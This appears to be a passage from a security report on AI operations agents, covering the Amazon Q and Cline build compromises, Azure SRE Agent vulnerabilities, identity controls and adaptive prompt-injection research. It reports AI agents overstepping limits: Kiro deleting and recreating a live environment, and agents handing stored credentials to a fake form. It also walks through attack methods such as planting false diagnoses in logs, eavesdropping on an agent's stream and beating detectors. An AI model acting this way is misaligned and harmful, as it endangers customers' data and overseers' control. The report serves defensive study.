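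The attacker wouldn't need release 39 or its old vulnerability, because their code would be running inside the checkout service, where it could read card numbers as customers entered them.

A list of the agent's own permissions wouldn't reveal this risk. Cline had limited its agent to reading code and writing to issues, but the agent could still save to the cache, which wasn't on that list. The shop would also need to check every place where the agent's machine can save something, and which other jobs use what is saved there. If one of those jobs can publish or deploy software, the agent is part of the route to production. Rizwan concludes from Cline's experience that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting those strangers run commands.

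After the Amazon Q incident, Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that companies should treat build systems like production systems. He also said, "AI wasn’t the problem. It was the bait." This describes well how the attacker got into Amazon Q's code, since stealing a token from a build requires no AI. It fits Cline less well, because there the agent itself probably gave the attacker a place to run code.

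An operations agent's security also depends on its supplier's build system. Amazon Q's users installed a release from AWS through the normal channel, and the attacker had written part of it. If this happened to an operations agent, the malicious release would have whatever production access each customer had already granted the agent. Restricting who can send the agent text wouldn't help, because the attacker's instructions would arrive in the update.

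Attacking a build has disadvantages. The attacker has to wait for the next release, and tests or outside monitoring may find the malicious code before then. The attacker also has to understand how the target's automated jobs fit together, although those of an open-source project like Cline are public.

An operations agent might not notice the result either. If release 43 caused payment errors, the shop's agent would probably roll back to release 42, which would also remove the malicious package. But code that quietly copies card numbers causes no errors, so the agent would have no reason to act. And if the malicious package is still in the cache after a rollback, the shop could build it into release 44.

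## Azure SRE Agent: when the agent's own access checks fail

An operations agent is also an online service with its own users, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that service may not need to deceive the agent. Microsoft disclosed two such flaws in Azure SRE Agent in 2026. One let strangers watch other companies' agents at work, and the other let people with limited access gain more. Both are in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws.

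### A genuine token from the wrong organisation

Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, discovered CVE-2026-32173, which Microsoft published on 2 April. Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) draws on his description of the flaw.

Azure SRE Agent streams its work live to the engineers using it. To join the stream, an engineer's software must present a token, a signed digital pass from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. Each organisation has its own directory of accounts in Entra ID, called a tenant.

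Suppose the bicycle-parts shop used Azure SRE Agent before the fix. An attacker could have listened in like this:

1. The attacker opens a free Entra ID account in a tenant of their own.
2. They request a token for the agent service. Microsoft had set up the service to work with accounts from any tenant, so Entra ID issues one.
3. They work out the web address of the shop's agent, which follows a predictable pattern.
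4. They connect and present the token. The service checks that the token is valid and that it is meant for this service. Both are true, so it lets them in.
5. The service sends them everything it sends to the shop's own engineers.

The service never checked whether the caller belonged to the shop's tenant or had any role on the shop's agent. Tsarimi needed about 15 lines of Python to exploit this.

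The check would have been simple to add. SecurityV0 (2026), a security company's analysis, points out that each token identifies the tenant it comes from, so the service could have compared that tenant with the one that owned the agent. This would have kept out users from other tenants but still admitted anyone with an account in the owner's tenant. Microsoft itself advises programmers to also check that the particular user or program has permission.

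The service identified users correctly but failed at authorisation, which is deciding what a user may do. Microsoft classified the flaw as improper authentication, which means failing to establish who someone is. A copy of the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-32173*, adds a more accurate second classification, "incorrect authorization".

### What an eavesdropper could see

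The stream contained the engineers' prompts, the agent's answers and its internal reasoning. It also contained every command the agent ran, along with its output and full arguments. In Enclave's test environment, the agent carried out a routine task and returned deployment credentials for live web applications.

Deployment credentials generally let whoever holds them publish new code to a website. If the shop's agent had displayed any, an attacker could have replaced the checkout service's code without inducing a rollback or messaging the agent. A flaw that only let outsiders read information could therefore have led to changes in live systems. This is an inference, since Enclave reported seeing such credentials only in its own test environment.

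The test result is compatible with Microsoft's security documentation for the agent, because the safeguard described there protects only the tokens the agent uses to run commands. Microsoft says that a separate service holds the agent's credentials, that these never enter the model's reasoning, and that the design makes stealing them "structurally impossible". The safeguard doesn't control what a command returns, and the results go back to the agent. If an engineer asks why a deployment is failing, the agent might run a command whose output includes a password for the application. That password would then appear in the stream, even though the agent's own tokens remained secret.

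Microsoft also says that each customer has a separate database and each agent has separate storage. This separation protects stored data, but it couldn't help once the service was sending a live copy to anyone who connected.

### Why the first flaw has two scores

Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) base score of 8.6 out of 10, while the NVD gives it 7.5. Under both ratings, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet, without privileges or help from a user, and read highly sensitive information.

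Microsoft and the NVD disagree only about what CVSS calls scope, which changes when a flaw in one component affects resources under a different security authority. Microsoft judged that this flaw changed scope, but the NVD did not. Microsoft's choice seems more reasonable, because a fault in its streaming service exposed information about customers' systems.

Microsoft's advisory also includes a score of 7.5, but the match with the NVD's score is a coincidence. CVSS lets a company lower its base score when there is no proven exploit code and an official fix exists. Microsoft's base score of 8.6 becomes 8.6 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 7.43, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

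Both scores record no effect on integrity, meaning the flaw itself didn't let an attacker change anything. That rating could considerably understate the danger to a customer whose agent displayed deployment credentials.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But customers couldn't have fixed it earlier themselves, and the only way they could have checked how the service handled tokens was to attack it, as Tsarimi did.

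### CVE-2026-62830 and the missing permission check

Microsoft disclosed the second flaw on 6 August, with a score of 9.9. According to its one-sentence public description, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), missing authorisation allows "an authorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network".

An "authorized attacker" here is someone who already has limited legitimate access. Privilege escalation means turning that access into permissions the person was never meant to have. At the shop, a junior employee, or a thief using a junior employee's account, might gain the power to change the payment system. The score implies that the attack is easy, works without anyone else's help, and can seriously affect the secrecy, integrity and availability of systems beyond the agent.

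| | CVE-2026-32173 | CVE-2026-62830 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Access the attacker needed | A free account in any tenant | An account with low privileges |
| What the attacker could do | Read the agent's live work | Gain greater permissions |
| Microsoft's base score | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| Public explanation of the method | Tsarimi's description | None from Microsoft |

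In the trade report *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow*, Callahan (2026) blames the "on-behalf-of" flow. Microsoft provides this flow so that an agent lacking a permission can use an administrator's for one operation.

A fault there could be serious. Microsoft's score is based on the assumption that the attack requires no action from anyone else, so the attacker could presumably have used borrowed permissions without waiting for an administrator's approval.

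The on-behalf-of explanation is possible, but Callahan gives no source for it, and Microsoft's description doesn't mention the flow. Callahan also says that an attacker who breaks the flow inherits the agent's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, though, the flow supplies a person's permissions when the agent's own are too narrow.

Callahan also reports that Microsoft has fixed this flaw on its own servers. Customers still had reason to review what the agent's identity could access, because that access would determine how much damage an attacker who had gained it could do.

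### What the agent added to an ordinary mistake

Services without AI also sometimes let people in without checking their permissions. Even if the model had resisted every prompt injection, the eavesdropper could still have exploited the first flaw, because doing so didn't involve sending the model anything.

Microsoft has published too little about the second flaw to show exactly how an attacker would have used it. Someone with limited access might have asked the agent for an operation reserved for administrators. In that case, they wouldn't have had to deceive the model, because the fault would lie in the software that should have checked their rights before carrying out the request.

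The agent made the consequences worse. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX Group, told Network World that an ordinary flaw in an online interface usually exposes one set of data, while an operations agent gathers logs, source code, commands and sometimes credentials in one place. He compared the leak to watching "a privileged operator think out loud".

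Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) describes a flaw in another Microsoft service, which monitors companies' identity systems. Like the first Azure SRE Agent flaw, it let intruders read information about other organisations. They obtained the email addresses of technical contacts and details such as the organisation's name, licence type and last synchronisation time. Microsoft says the flaw exposed no passwords, authentication tokens or details of the customers' servers.

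Someone eavesdropping on the shop's agent during the payment fault could have learned much more. The agent would have named the services involved, shown how checkout reached the database and explained which release had caused the errors. An intruder normally has to piece this together slowly after breaking in, and may be detected while searching.

Hagenah also cautioned that the leak didn't automatically give an attacker control of a customer's infrastructure, because the attacker still needed a credential or another way to act. In a flaw like CVE-2026-62830, the agent's permissions matter more than what it knows. An attacker who gained a read-only agent's rights might see the shop's logs, while one who gained a Privileged agent's rights could change live systems.

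### How leaked reasoning could improve a false diagnosis

An attacker could also use what they overheard to deceive the agent later. Suppose they listen while the shop's agent investigates a real payment fault. They learn the internal names of the services and runbooks, that the agent always compares the time of the first error with the deployment history, and that it gives more weight to messages from the database than to those from the search page. They could then write a false note that blames the latest release, gives the right time and refers to a real runbook. This note would fit how the agent investigates much better than a guess would.

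The live stream could be even more useful as feedback. An attacker could plant a false diagnosis and watch the agent reject it because, for example, the deployment history shows no change to the web server. They could then remove the claim about that change and try again. Pasquini and colleagues' AIOpsDoom attacker has to work without seeing the agent's reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' memory experiments, feedback from practice runs made attacks more successful, though those attackers didn't eavesdrop on a live agent.

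An attacker watching the stream could also see which proposals an engineer questioned and which they approved within seconds, then imitate those approved quickly.

This is inference, and nobody appears to have tested it on an operations agent. It is plausible partly because true details already help attackers deceive people. After the Connect Health leak, Microsoft warned customers to expect phishing messages that mentioned their organisation or the service. An administrator quoted by Help Net Security gave the example of a fake alert about a failed synchronisation, which real details would make believable.

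Leaked reasoning might give an attacker little extra help against a weak agent, since AIOpsDoom usually succeeded without inside knowledge. It would help most against an agent that usually rejects false diagnoses. An attacker who had already seen working deployment credentials in the stream would have little reason to write a false diagnosis.

### What the records can show about exploitation

Microsoft lists CVE-2026-32173 as not exploited. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which entered "none" for exploitation on 3 April. That entry means CISA knew of no active exploitation or public exploit code, not that anyone had checked every connection to the service and found no intruders.

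Tsarimi says that an eavesdropper left no trace on the customer's side, so a company could neither notice the intrusion at the time nor investigate it later. Microsoft's list of the telemetry that customers receive includes conversations, outgoing tool calls, errors and agent events, but not who was connected to the live stream.

Microsoft may have had better records. In the Connect Health case, it found the flaw more than three months after introducing it, but it still established that intruders had read customers' data, and it notified the organisations affected. Its "not exploited" label for Azure SRE Agent is strong evidence if it kept similar records of connections to the agent and checked them. Otherwise, the label means only that nobody had reported an attack. Microsoft doesn't say in its advisory whether it had such records or checked them.

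The period of exposure is also unclear. SecurityV0 says it ran from the start of the public preview until Microsoft's fix, but Microsoft's advisory doesn't date the fix. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 10 March, the day the product left preview. That doesn't show when Microsoft learned of the flaw, because companies can reserve numbers before assigning them to specific flaws.

CraftedSignal, a threat-monitoring service, listed no known exploitation of CVE-2026-62830 at release, and Callahan found no published exploit code for it. An attacker who used this flaw to change a live system should have left more evidence, because Azure logs such changes. But if the change appeared under the agent's identity, engineers could easily mistake it for a normal repair.

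Enclave advises companies that used the preview to treat that period as potentially exposed and review any credentials that passed through the agent. Saved conversations can help but may be incomplete. Microsoft says the agent discards raw query results when a conversation ends, so an eavesdropper could have kept output that the customer no longer has. The shop would be safer replacing every credential the agent might have displayed, but it would be much harder to change everything an eavesdropper had learned about how its systems work and its agent reasons.

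## How agent security compares with identity and access management

Both flaws in Azure SRE Agent let people past an identity and access management (IAM) check that should have stopped them. But an operations agent acting on a false diagnosis can do harm even when its company's IAM works perfectly.

### A harmful rollback that passes every check

Suppose the bicycle-parts shop has excellent IAM. At 14:15, an attacker's bad requests set off an alert. By 14:20, the shop's agent has read the attacker's note in the error log and decided to roll back the checkout service from release 42 to release 39, which exposes card numbers. It sends the command to the deployment system.

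The deployment system starts with authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request. The shop has given the agent its own account and a secret key that nobody else holds. The agent signs the command with this key, so the deployment system correctly identifies the agent as the sender. Many companies couldn't be sure who sent the command. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents, which makes it hard to tell later who did what.

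Authorization determines what an identity may do. The agent's role, a named set of permissions, includes rolling back the checkout service, so the command passes this check too.

Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. The shop's agent can't read the payroll or delete the order database. But its task is to repair the checkout service, and rollbacks are among the most common repairs, so a careful reviewer would have left the rollback permission in place.

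The shop also uses short-lived credentials. NIST points out that anyone who obtains a long-lived key can use it, and that companies often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. When an incident opens, the shop's agent receives a token that works for ten minutes and only for the checkout service. A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to the agent's secret key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. At 14:20, the token is five minutes old and still valid.

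Short-lived tokens help much more against theft than against deception. If the shop has three incidents a month, the agent holds a valid token for 30 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. A thief who broke into the agent's machine at a random moment would find a valid token about 0.07% of the time. An attacker who deceives the agent avoids those odds by causing errors that open an incident, which leads the shop's own systems to issue the token.

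In delegation, the agent acts with permissions passed to it by a user or another service. A safe arrangement only ever narrows those permissions. If A is the set of actions the agent's role allows, U the set the engineer on duty may perform, and T the set the current task calls for, the agent may perform only

A ∩ U ∩ T,

the actions that appear in all three sets. Rolling back the checkout service appears in all three. The attacker's own permissions aren't in the formula because the attacker never made a request to the deployment system.

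The final function is audit, which means keeping a record of who did what. The shop's log correctly shows that the checkout agent, acting for the engineer on duty, rolled back the service at 14:20 during an open incident, but it has no record of the person who wrote the note. Many companies would know even less. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent works through an employee's account, the log may not show whether the employee or the agent initiated an action.

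In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance describes a confused deputy attack in which the harmful action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs may look legitimate, which can delay detection.

### Stolen access and misdirected access

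IAM is designed mainly to stop people from using access that isn't theirs. Kovalsky describes an example in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI sales chat agent. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, and the attackers used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations. They didn't have to deceive Drift. Narrower permissions and tokens tied to Drift's own keys would probably have limited the theft.

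At the shop, nobody steals anything until the rollback is complete. The agent uses its own access, but an outsider has influenced what it uses that access for.

Tests by Okta, which sells identity software, show how one problem can lead to the other. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* reports that Okta's researchers asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business. Without being asked to, the agent entered all its stored credentials, including passwords and a GitHub access token, in a visible field. Another agent refused to give a token in a chat, but the researchers manipulated it into posting a screenshot that showed the token. Either mistake would have given a stranger working credentials. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach prevents this kind of leak, but not a harmful rollback, for which the attacker needs no credentials.

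An agent's security posture is the overall state of its defences, including its permissions, inputs, model, memory, action checks and monitoring. Identity and access management (IAM) is therefore one part of it.

| | IAM | Agent security posture |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Accounts, credentials and the resources they give access to | Also the decisions an agent makes with its access |
| What counts as compromise | Someone uses an identity or permission they shouldn't have | Also an outsider determining what the agent does with valid permissions |
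| How a company reviews permissions | Compares each role with the job it is for | Also considers the worst use of each permission and who can influence the agent's evidence |
| What logs prove | Which identity made a request, when, and whether the system allowed it | What the agent read and what reply it received, but not which text caused the decision |
| How a company revokes access | Disables the account and cancels its tokens | Also removes false memories and altered files, and replaces the model if necessary |
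| How mature the standards and tools are | Widely used standards, with extensions for agents still developing | Early guidance and mostly experimental tools |

Permission reviews are difficult even within IAM. Kovalsky, of the security company Netskope, uses "authority drift" to describe how an agent's access grows after approval. The agent may inherit access from a system it connects to, or a developer may add a tool to solve an urgent problem. Nobody then reviews the agent's combined access. The shop might approve an agent that reads logs, connect it to the deployment system in March and to the firewall in June, and never ask what an attacker could do with all three.

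Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise against giving one agent the combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This is a good rule for preventing data theft, but it might not prevent the shop's rollback, because the agent needs only untrusted content and permission to change releases and doesn't have to send anything outside the company.

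The same specialists recommend collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before adjusting the rules that detect suspicious behaviour, because systems designed to monitor people may mistake that activity for an attack. This should help the shop notice if its agent suddenly started reading payroll data, but a rollback during a payment fault would look normal in any month's records.

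Revoking access is also only a partial remedy. If the shop's engineers disabled the agent at 14:25, it couldn't make any more changes. But release 39 would still be running, and the agent's memory might still contain a false record of a successful repair.

### Where the evidence came from and what the repair would do

The shop also needs to know where the agent's evidence came from. If the agent based its diagnosis on a line that a visitor typed into the search box, the deployment system could require more evidence before allowing a rollback. IAM normally records that the agent made the request, but not where the reasons for it came from.

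NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the sources of an agent's prompts and data so that decisions about its actions can take those sources into account. This could prevent the shop's rollback if the information about sources survived each time the agent summarised or saved what it had read. The experiments on memory showed that agents easily lose such information.

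Verifying an agent's identity does not establish that its model and memory are intact. An agent with a backdoored model would sign its requests with the same key as before, so the deployment system would recognise it as the same agent. Booth and colleagues ask for advice on identifying agents, limiting their permissions, logging their actions and dealing with prompt injection, but not on poisoned training data or false memories. They also exclude systems that consist only of a model and its training data. This scope is reasonable for a project about identity, but a company could follow the resulting guidance and still have a compromised model.

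Finally, the shop needs to check an action's purpose and effect. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey its intent. A statement of intent would expose an agent pursuing a goal outside its task, but would reveal little about a deceived agent, which would truthfully report that it was trying to end the payment errors.

The effect is easier to check because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Release 39 has a known vulnerability, and the shop can record that fact somewhere the agent can't change. Some IAM standards could help the shop use that record. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program request a specific action instead of broad access. The shop's agent would have to request permission to "return checkout to release 39", not just "change checkout", so the request would include the release number. But someone would still have to give the system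 that grants permission a rule against release 39.

The boundary between IAM and other controls is partly a matter of definition. A permission system that checks known vulnerabilities, the origin of evidence and current traffic could stop many harmful repairs. But most of that information has nothing to do with identity, and a company that buys an IAM product shouldn't assume the product includes it.

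### The outage linked to Amazon's Kiro

A real outage is a useful test of how much IAM can explain. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to change AWS Cost Explorer, a live system that customers use to examine their AWS spending. The Financial Times reported the following February, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was unavailable for 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter.

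Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

The case shows how a damaging choice by an AI tool could get past the company's controls, but not whether an outsider could have induced the deletion, since neither account involves an attacker.

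In its published reply, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the Financial Times included Amazon's explanation about permissions. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible on what happened, but they differ over the cause. Kiro's choice and the excessive permissions were both necessary for the outage, because the deletion would have failed under a narrower role and the permissions would have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair.

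Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual change. An engineer with the same role did have the permissions to delete the environment by hand, but that doesn't show an engineer would have been equally likely to do so. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. The Financial Times quoted a senior AWS employee who knew of at least two outages and called them "entirely foreseeable". Neither statement includes the number of changes made by people and by AI tools, which is needed to compare how often each makes mistakes.

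It is also unclear how bad Kiro's decision was, because the newspaper doesn't report what fault Kiro was trying to fix. Recreating a broken environment is a normal repair for some systems, especially those used for testing, but it can be a terrible choice for a system that customers are using.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. NIST warns against this arrangement because the agent can impersonate the user and act with all of the user's access. A separate, narrower identity for Kiro might have prevented the outage even if the model were no better at repairs, which supports Amazon's explanation.

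Amazon went further than correcting a role and introduced mandatory peer review for production access. According to the Financial Times, a second person would normally have approved such changes, but the engineers in these incidents hadn't required that approval. If the reviewer examines each change, the review could catch a bad decision made with correct permissions. However, The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

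The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident, which three employees linked to Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements could be true if only an internal system failed.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) cites an internal note that listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted a reference to AI's role before engineers met to discuss the outages. Amazon said only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than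 it should have. As with Kiro, this explains why a mistake had such a large effect, but not why a person or an AI made it.

Tighter permissions would probably have been enough in Kiro's case. But if an operations agent's job includes rebuilding failed environments, it should have permission to delete them, and someone reviewing its IAM permissions would find nothing to fix.

### NIST's work on agent identity

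NIST is trying to adapt existing IAM standards to agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026. The paper considers standards such as OAuth, which programs use to get limited access to other services, and SPIFFE, which gives running software its own cryptographic identity. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026).

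In September, according to FedScoop, the centre outlined a demonstration of how to identify agents and control their access in software development and operations. This part of the project is the closest to the shop's situation. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should be involved when the stakes are high. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions, and a company should keep the agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try.

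NIST says that stopping a confused deputy attack requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions, in which the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. These controls would help greatly if the attacker used the note to tell the shop's agent to read the payroll, because the agent lacks that permission and couldn't grant it to itself. The rollback to release 39 is harder to stop because the agent is allowed to do it, and a deterministic system without a rule about vulnerable releases would approve it every time.

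The project is still at an early stage. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed it as soliciting comments, which the centre now reviews on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) By then the centre had published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources. According to Biometric Update, NIST plans a practical guide with working examples and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

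Industry groups are at a similar stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that agents rely on IAM systems for fine-grained results, but that those systems are still maturing. Its AuthZEN specification gives programs a standard way to check with a separate service whether to allow an action. A company could use it to keep that decision outside the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also released the first version of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March.

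Help Net Security reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top threat to AI applications. This threat arises even before an agent has any tools, and an agent's inputs can be insecure even when its identity is secure.

### A flaw in Microsoft's agent identities

Systems that manage agent identities can have their own security flaws. Microsoft's Agent Identity Platform, released as a preview, gives AI agents separate identities in Entra ID. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for the people who manage these identities, and the role was supposed to cover only agents.

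Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* explains how someone with this role could take over other programs' identities, which Entra ID calls service principals. The person could make themselves the owner of a service principal, add a credential to it, and log in as that program with all its permissions.

If the shop had given a junior employee this role to register its repair agent, the employee could have taken over the identity of the deployment system, which might be allowed to change every service the shop runs. Silverfort, a security company, found that most organisations have at least one service principal with powerful permissions, although few were using the new role yet.

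According to The Hacker News, Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft fixed it across its cloud services on 9 April. The flaw was an ordinary authorization mistake in a system meant to make agents safer, and the attack didn't require an AI model or a working agent.

This weakens the claim that a company can rely on IAM alone, because a mistake in the IAM system can remove the limits on every agent it controls. A separate check on which releases may run would have given the shop some protection even if someone had taken over the deployment system's identity, as long as that identity couldn't change the check. Separate agent identities are still worth having, since sharing employees' accounts would create worse problems.

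### How companies manage agent identities

There is little good evidence about how many companies follow this advice. The most specific figures come from Kiteworks, a security vendor, whose *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 63% of organisations can't enforce limits on what agents use their access for, 60% can't quickly stop a misbehaving agent, and 55% can't isolate AI systems from the wider network.

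Kiteworks quotes these percentages without giving the number of organisations surveyed or the wording of the questions. One respondent could have taken "quickly" to mean seconds and another a working day. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, itself published by a software vendor, repeats the figures but warns that they come from a vendor, not a government. The figures suggest that many companies lack basic controls, but they are too weak for a precise estimate.

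Kovalsky argues that most US agencies can't yet meet the joint guidance, citing a May 2026 survey of 275 federal respondents. He says few agencies could produce, on demand, a list of everything their agents can reach. His employer, Netskope, sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Broader surveys provide little evidence of whether agents have their own identities. Help Net Security repeats a McKinsey estimate that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance, but governance can include anything from staff policies to legal reviews. The 600 responses to NIST's paper on agent identity aren't a representative sample, because people who respond to such a paper already care about the subject.

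A better survey would test companies' abilities instead of asking what they believe they can do. It would have each company name one agent with production access, list its permissions and measure how long it takes to revoke them.

### The case for relying on strict IAM

The main argument for strict IAM, as SC Media puts it, is that an agent can't reveal a secret it never received or misuse a privilege it never had. The result of a permission check also doesn't depend on how persuasive an attacker's text is, while a model's response can change with the wording.

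Real cases support this argument. Better IAM could have prevented or reduced the problems with Amazon Q, Cline, Azure SRE Agent, Drift and Kiro. The evidence about deceived operations agents, by contrast, comes from experiments. A company that can make only one improvement should probably choose IAM.

Strict IAM could even stop the rollback to release 39. The shop could let its agent roll back only to the release immediately before the current one, which is 41 when release 42 is running. The agent might still follow the attacker's note, but the deployment system would reject the command.

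This rule works only because the vulnerable release is several versions old. If release 42 had fixed the vulnerability, release 41 would still have it, and the rule would allow the rollback the attacker wanted. The rule would also block some good repairs. If a fault introduced in release 41 was discovered only after release 42, the agent would need to return to release 40.

Permissions are enough on their own only if every permitted action is acceptable in every situation an attacker could create. Restarting one of many identical copies of a program nearly meets this condition, although repeated restarts could still cause trouble. Rollbacks, traffic changes and new firewall rules usually don't meet it, because an action that fixes a problem in one situation can create a security hole in another.

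Least privilege is even harder to establish for an agent meant to handle unforeseen faults. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can do so when the agent's required actions may not be predictable. Suppose the shop's incidents call for twelve kinds of repair, and four of them resolve 90% of incidents. Engineers must handle the remaining 10% if the agent has permission for only those four, but granting it all twelve lets a successful attacker use any of them. The eight rare repairs might include restoring a database or changing a network route, which could do far more damage than a restart.

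The joint government guidance, quoted by Zuplo, offers a partial answer, which is to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". The shop could give its agent four standing permissions and grant each of the others only when an incident requires it. This would protect the rarely needed permissions from theft almost all the time.

But an engineer has to decide whether an incident calls for a particular repair, and usually grants the permission based on the agent's own diagnosis. If an attacker supplied that diagnosis, the engineer is judging the attacker's argument. NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, much as attackers send repeated login prompts until someone approves one. It also warns that an agent with tightly limited access may look for forgotten credentials or vulnerabilities to get around the limits.

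A shop with simple systems might reasonably limit the agent to the four permissions and call an engineer for everything else, but it would lose much of the benefit of an agent that can respond to new faults at any hour. To keep that benefit, the shop would need a way to check an unusual repair without relying on the agent's explanation. As one reader commented on NIST's August post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

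## Controls that still work when the agent is deceived

Filters meant to protect an operations agent from an attacker's text missed nearly all the planted text in the AIOpsDoom and LogJack experiments. The attackers in those experiments hadn't designed their text to get past a particular filter, whereas a determined attacker would study the defence first.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

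Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences in this way. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks.

In Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks, a program repeatedly writes a text, scores how close the text came to working, and uses the most promising attempts to write new ones.

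| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
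| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text makes a model fail a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers matter less for operations agents because they mainly guard against users who try to misuse a model themselves. The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best.

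The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together beat all 40 challenges. One successful text claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. Like AIOpsDoom's messages, it presented the harmful action as part of the job.

These attackers had advantages that an outsider attacking the bicycle-parts shop would lack. They had plenty of computing power and saw the result of every attempt. When they attacked a detector, their program also received its confidence score. But an outsider could practise on their own copy of a public detector first. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

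### Stronger models and stronger attackers in 2026

Better training has since produced more resistant models. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on inputs that contain an attack. The original model receives the same input without the attack and scores each token of the new model's answer, so the new model learns which parts of its answer obeyed the attacker.

An attacker model trained to break this defence succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 94.0% against the earlier Meta-SecAlign method, but the test used general instructions, not tools. In a tool-calling test, one fixed attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases against this defence and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign, so the advantage may be much smaller for agents.

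Attackers have improved too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents search together for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, resisting the attacks in 87% of 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, but in only 66% when they had up to 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three open models in 1% each.

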